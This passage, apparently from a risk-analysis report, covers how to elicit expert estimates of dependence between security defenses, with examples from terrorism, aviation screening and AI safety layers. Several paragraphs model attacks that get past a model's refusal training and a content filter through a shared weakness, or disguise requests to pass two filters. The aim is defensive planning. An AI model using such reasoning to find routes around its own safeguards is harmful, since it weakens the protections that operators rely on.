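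Other analysts, including Ezell and colleagues, have defended conventional methods for assessing terrorism risk. *Sequential Refined Partitioning* recommends a compromise in which experts separately judge the attackers' motives, resources and capabilities and the defender's weak points. This makes the reasoning clearer but gives the experts no new information about what the attackers know. In a reply to critics, Brown and Cox wrote that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

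Their own remedy is to list what attackers might be able to find out, treat each row as possible without deciding which is correct, and choose the defense whose worst result is least bad. Here that means preparing lightly for both plans, with 144,000 expected deaths at worst, compared with 342,000 for B and 612,000 for A. This choice adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attackers turn out to know nothing.

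Improving one defense can also change the dependence between defenses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 attacks get past a model's refusal training, and that 30 of these use a weakness that also gets them past the filter. The filter catches the other 70, so it misses 30 percent of the attacks that reach it. The company then fixes most of the training's other flaws, which stops 60 of those 70 attacks. Now 40 attacks get past the training, and the filter still misses 30 of them, or 75 percent. If the attackers behind half of the 60 blocked attacks switch to the shared weakness, 60 attacks get past both layers, twice as many as before the fix.

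An expert who estimated 30 percent was right about the old system, but that estimate may not hold once the defenses change. Questions to experts should therefore describe the defenses as they will be after the planned change and specify that attackers have had time to study them.

### Estimates that go out of date

Even if attackers never react to a particular defense, better AI changes what they can do. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models describe one likely attack against one assumed set of defenses. Modeling these changes, as a dynamic Bayesian network does, requires estimating more numbers.

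The simpler reply is to set conditions under which each estimate expires. Workshop participants broadly agreed that estimates should be updated when new evidence appears, not only on a schedule. Such evidence would include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, or the failure of an important assumption. This requires recording the assumptions behind each estimate, the evidence for them, and how confident the experts were.

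The facilitator can also ask each expert what would change their recommendation about dependence. An expert who thinks two filters fail independently because they come from different suppliers might answer, "If one supplier started using the other's model." The company then knows what to watch for, but someone has to do that monitoring, and workshop participants worried that AI risk modeling and testing both have too few resources to keep up.

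### What if attackers read the estimates?

Brown and Cox describe how an estimate can become wrong because attackers know about it. In their example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. Attackers who know the ranking avoid the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard, so they choose the third. An estimate can also come true because attackers follow it. If they are unsure what will work and choose whatever the experts ranked as most likely to succeed, a random ranking would be just as accurate.

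Participants in the workshop supported sharing general findings widely and details only with trusted technical bodies. They thought that a model's structure may often be more useful to share than its exact numbers, which may be more sensitive. But sharing the structure could be dangerous when the model covers dependence, because a diagram of which defenses share a weakness would show attackers where to look, even with every number removed.

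Keeping the defender's analysis secret also has limits. The attackers in the table above never see it, and they still do better by researching their own plans.

Brown and Cox suggest that well-informed attackers can be less of a threat, because they give up on plans that won't work. In their example, attackers who can research both plans attack with probability 0.72 instead of 1, but every attack succeeds. The probability of a successful attack is therefore 0.72, compared with 0.6 when the attackers know nothing useful. Their more general point is better. A defender who reveals strong countermeasures may deter attackers, which is not possible with mechanical parts such as pumps.

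### Missing causes and exact-looking numbers

A panel can only judge the causes it has thought of, so its estimate of joint failure is often too low. How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. Suppose the panel estimates that one plan lets 2 percent of attacks through and another lets 3 percent through, but an overlooked cause would defeat either plan in 1 percent of cases. The true figures are then about 3 and 4 percent. The first plan is still better, but it would no longer meet a limit of 2.5 percent. A cause that affects only one plan could reverse their order, so experts comparing plans should look hardest for such causes.

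Exact numbers can also make a panel look more knowledgeable than it is. Jackson and colleagues warn that a very detailed model may give a false sense of accuracy when its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Workshop participants preferred to combine several weak sources of evidence into an estimate that is at least the right order of magnitude. Reporting "between 1 and 5 percent" instead of "2.7 percent" helps if the analyst also checks whether both ends of the range lead to the same decision. Otherwise readers will probably use the middle of the range.

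### Independence is an estimate too

The objections apply equally to a planner who refuses to estimate dependence and multiplies failure rates instead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) first multiplies the failure rates of layers of AI defense, then adds that the result needs correcting where the layers don't fail independently. A planner who leaves out the correction assumes zero dependence, usually without considering whether that is plausible.

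Experts can be badly wrong and still do better than assuming independence. For fire dampers, the oil and gas industry's handbook gave a beta of 5 percent, while the estimate from Norwegian field records was 20 percent. If each damper fails with probability 0.01, two fail together with probability 0.0021 using the field figure, 0.0006 using the handbook's and 0.0001 under independence. The handbook's beta therefore makes the probability of joint failure too low by a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 20 for assuming independence.

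Expert judgment can also be worse than assuming independence. If a very reliable backup does fail independently, even THERP's "low" dependence level can make the estimate about fifty times too high, and the company might pay for a layer it doesn't need.

Experts may also know how defenses are related without knowing exact probabilities. Dung and Mai give no probabilities for the failure modes that alignment techniques share, but they conclude that research should often favor a technique that shares few failure modes with the others, even if it is less reliable by itself. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open how much less reliable the technique can be before it stops being the better choice.

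### A question with only two answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's existing defense fails against 10 percent of serious attacks, and the company can afford to add one of two layers. The first fails against only 5 percent but may share the existing defense's weaknesses. The second fails against 30 percent, for reasons unrelated to those weaknesses.

With the weaker layer, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 of attacks get past both defenses. With the strong layer, the share is 0.1 times the probability that it fails when the existing defense has failed. The strong layer is therefore better only if that probability is below 0.3.

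| If the existing defense has failed, the strong layer fails with probability | Attacks that get past both | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (independence) | 0.5% | Strong layer |
| 0.2 | 2% | Strong layer |
| 0.3 | 3% | Either |
| 0.4 | 4% | Weaker layer |
| 0.5 (maximum) | 5% | Weaker layer |

Experts only need to say whether their estimate is above or below 0.3. If seven experts gave answers between 0.08 and 0.25, their estimates of the risk would differ by up to a factor of three, but all seven would recommend the strong layer. On THERP's scale, they would choose between "moderate" dependence, which gives 0.19, and "high", which gives 0.53.

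Changing the existing defense's failure rate from 10 to 20 percent doesn't change which layer is better, because it scales the combined failure rate by the same factor for either layer. If the strong layer failed against fewer than 3 percent of attacks overall, it would be the better choice regardless of dependence, because the two defenses can't fail together more often than the strong layer fails.

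The same judgment may be useless for a different decision. If a regulator required that fewer than 1 percent of attacks get past both defenses, the company would have to show that the strong layer's conditional failure probability is below 0.1. An expert who is confident only that it is below 0.3 couldn't help the company show this.

### When the experts can't say which side

An expert who can't choose a single probability may still be able to give a range, and sometimes that is enough to decide. If the expert is sure that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.25, every value in the range favors the strong layer. A range from 0.2 to 0.45 includes the break-even point, so the analyst needs more than the range to decide.

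**Worst-case analysis** compares each option's highest possible risk. With that second range, up to 4.5 percent of attacks could get past the strong layer, compared with 3 percent for the weaker one, so a cautious company would buy the weaker layer.

But the 3 percent depends on the claim that the weaker layer's failures are unrelated to the existing defense's. The failure rates alone don't rule out that the weaker layer fails every time the existing defense does, which would let 10 percent of attacks through. With the strong layer, at most 5 percent would get through. A company that relied on no expert judgment would therefore choose the strong layer, while one that accepted the claim of independence would choose the weaker one. Experts should examine that claim as carefully as they examine the strong layer's weaknesses.

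In larger models, the worst pattern of dependence isn't always obvious. Benoumechiara, Michel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs*, use a computer program to search for it. The program keeps each input's own distribution fixed and tries different strengths of dependence to find the worst result. When there are many inputs, it adds one link at a time, starting with the pairs that matter most. They found that perfect dependence was often, but not always, the worst case. In the earlier example of two ways into a network that each work with probability 0.4, the worst case is that they never work on the same occasion. Attackers then have a 0.8 chance of getting in, twice as high as with perfect dependence.

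**Keeping experts' models separate** shows whether their disagreement matters. Suppose half the panel puts the strong layer's conditional failure probability at 0.1 and the other half puts it at 0.4. The average, 0.25, favors the strong layer and hides that half the panel would choose the other layer. Zhang and Shields do something similar with data, keeping a set of plausible copulas instead of choosing one. They also get results for the whole set from a single simulation, so having many candidates needn't take much more computing time.

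Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. If so, the model is at least consistent, though it could still be wrong.

### Paying for a test

When the experts' disagreement does change the decision, the analyst can calculate how much settling it would be worth. Suppose the two halves of the divided panel are equally likely to be right. The company faces 20 serious attacks a year, each of which would cost $5 million if it succeeded.

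Without more information, the company should choose the strong layer, which lets through an average of 2.5 percent of attacks. If it knew which half of the panel was right, it would choose the strong layer when the probability was 0.1 and the weaker layer when it was 0.4. It would then let through 1 percent of attacks in the first case and 3 percent in the second, an average of 2 percent. Reducing the average by half a percentage point is worth $500,000 a year, so the company shouldn't pay more than that for a perfect answer that stays valid for a year.

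A real test can come close to that. The company could run about 200 attacks, of which around 20 should get past the existing defense, and count how many of those also get past the strong layer. The expected number is 2 if the optimists are right and 8 if the pessimists are. If the company chose the weaker layer whenever five or more got through, it would choose correctly about 95 percent of the time. Allowing for the mistakes, the test is worth about $430,000 if the testers are as skilled as real attackers.

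If all the panel's estimates had been below 0.3, the same test would have had no value for this decision, however much it improved the estimate. Brown and Cox state the general rule that information has no value if it cannot change a decision.

### Eighteen layers against a bomb

Published cases in which dependence changed a security decision seem rare. The terrorism example in *Sequential Refined Partitioning* illustrated a method and did not lead to a decision. The paper also reports that a commercial terrorism model used by insurers leaves out dependence between targets.

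Stewart and Mueller's (2018) *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* is a case where dependence probably didn't matter. They considered 18 things that could stop a terrorist group from bombing an American airliner, including intelligence work, checkpoint screening, a faulty bomb and the chance that the plane survives the explosion. Because they lacked data, they turned phrases such as "probably not" into probabilities (25 percent for that one). Treating the 18 as independent, they calculated that 93.1 percent of attempts would fail. They then weighed costs against benefits and found that air marshals and behavior detection officers, who together cost nearly $1.3 billion a year, were not worth the money.

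Stewart and Mueller defend the assumption that security layers are independent by arguing that few layers influence each other. Airport dogs, for example, work equally well whether or not there is an air marshal on the plane. But layers can fail together without influencing each other. A dog and a scanner might both miss the same well-hidden explosive.

They also argue that dependence would make little difference, because doubling or halving the layers' success rates has little effect on the total. But changing the rates doesn't test what happens when layers fail together. If the 16 security layers failed together as often as their individual rates allow, with the faulty bomb and the plane's survival still independent, the total would be about 77 percent, compared with a low of 85.6 percent in their main set of tests. The share of bombers who succeed would rise from 7 to 23 percent.

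In Stewart and Mueller's model, air marshals are on 20 percent of flights and stop a bomb 5 percent of the time when present, so they stop at most 1 percent of attempts. If defenses fail independently of each other, most of those attempts would have failed anyway, and marshals reduce the success rate by only 0.07 percentage points.

The reduction would be largest, a full percentage point, if the marshals stopped only bombers whom nothing else would have stopped. Marshals cost $1.055 billion a year, so even then they would be worth the money only if bombing attempts would cause over $100 billion in damage a year without any security. *Sequential Refined Partitioning* puts the monetary loss from the September 11 attacks at up to $60 billion. So no pattern of dependence is likely to reverse the decision, at least for bombings. The calculation leaves out hijackings and any attackers whom the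 marshals deter.

Stewart and Mueller also considered attackers who adapt. If terrorists trick an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb, they can defeat intelligence, police work and passenger pre-screening at once. Even if those three layers never worked, 88.6 percent of attempts would still fail. But the bomb would then need a timer or a pressure trigger, which makes it more likely to be faulty. If the chance of a fault rises from 35 to 50 percent, the share of attempts that fail goes back up to 91.2 percent. AI defenses may sometimes benefit in the same way, when the disguise needed to get a request past two filters makes the model's answer less useful.

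### A procedure for analysts

The steps below are a synthesis of the methods in this section, not an established protocol.

1. Write down the decision and its options, and calculate the conditional probability at which the best option changes.
2. Calculate the best and worst results that the failure rates alone allow for each option. If one option wins in every case, choose it without asking about dependence.
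3. Ask experts to list the causes that could make the defenses fail together, and what attackers could learn or change. Describe the defenses as they will be after the decision.
4. Ask each expert privately which side of the break-even point the probability is on, then ask for a range and the reasons. Do this for supposedly unrelated defenses too.
5. Work out the best option separately for each expert. If they all favor the same one, choose it and report how far their estimates of the risk differ.
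6. If they favor different options, calculate what an answer would be worth, and run a test if it costs less than that.
7. If no test is possible, choose the option with the least bad worst result across the answers that the panel considers plausible.
8. Record the assumptions and the events that would reopen the decision, and show the list of shared weaknesses only to people who need it.
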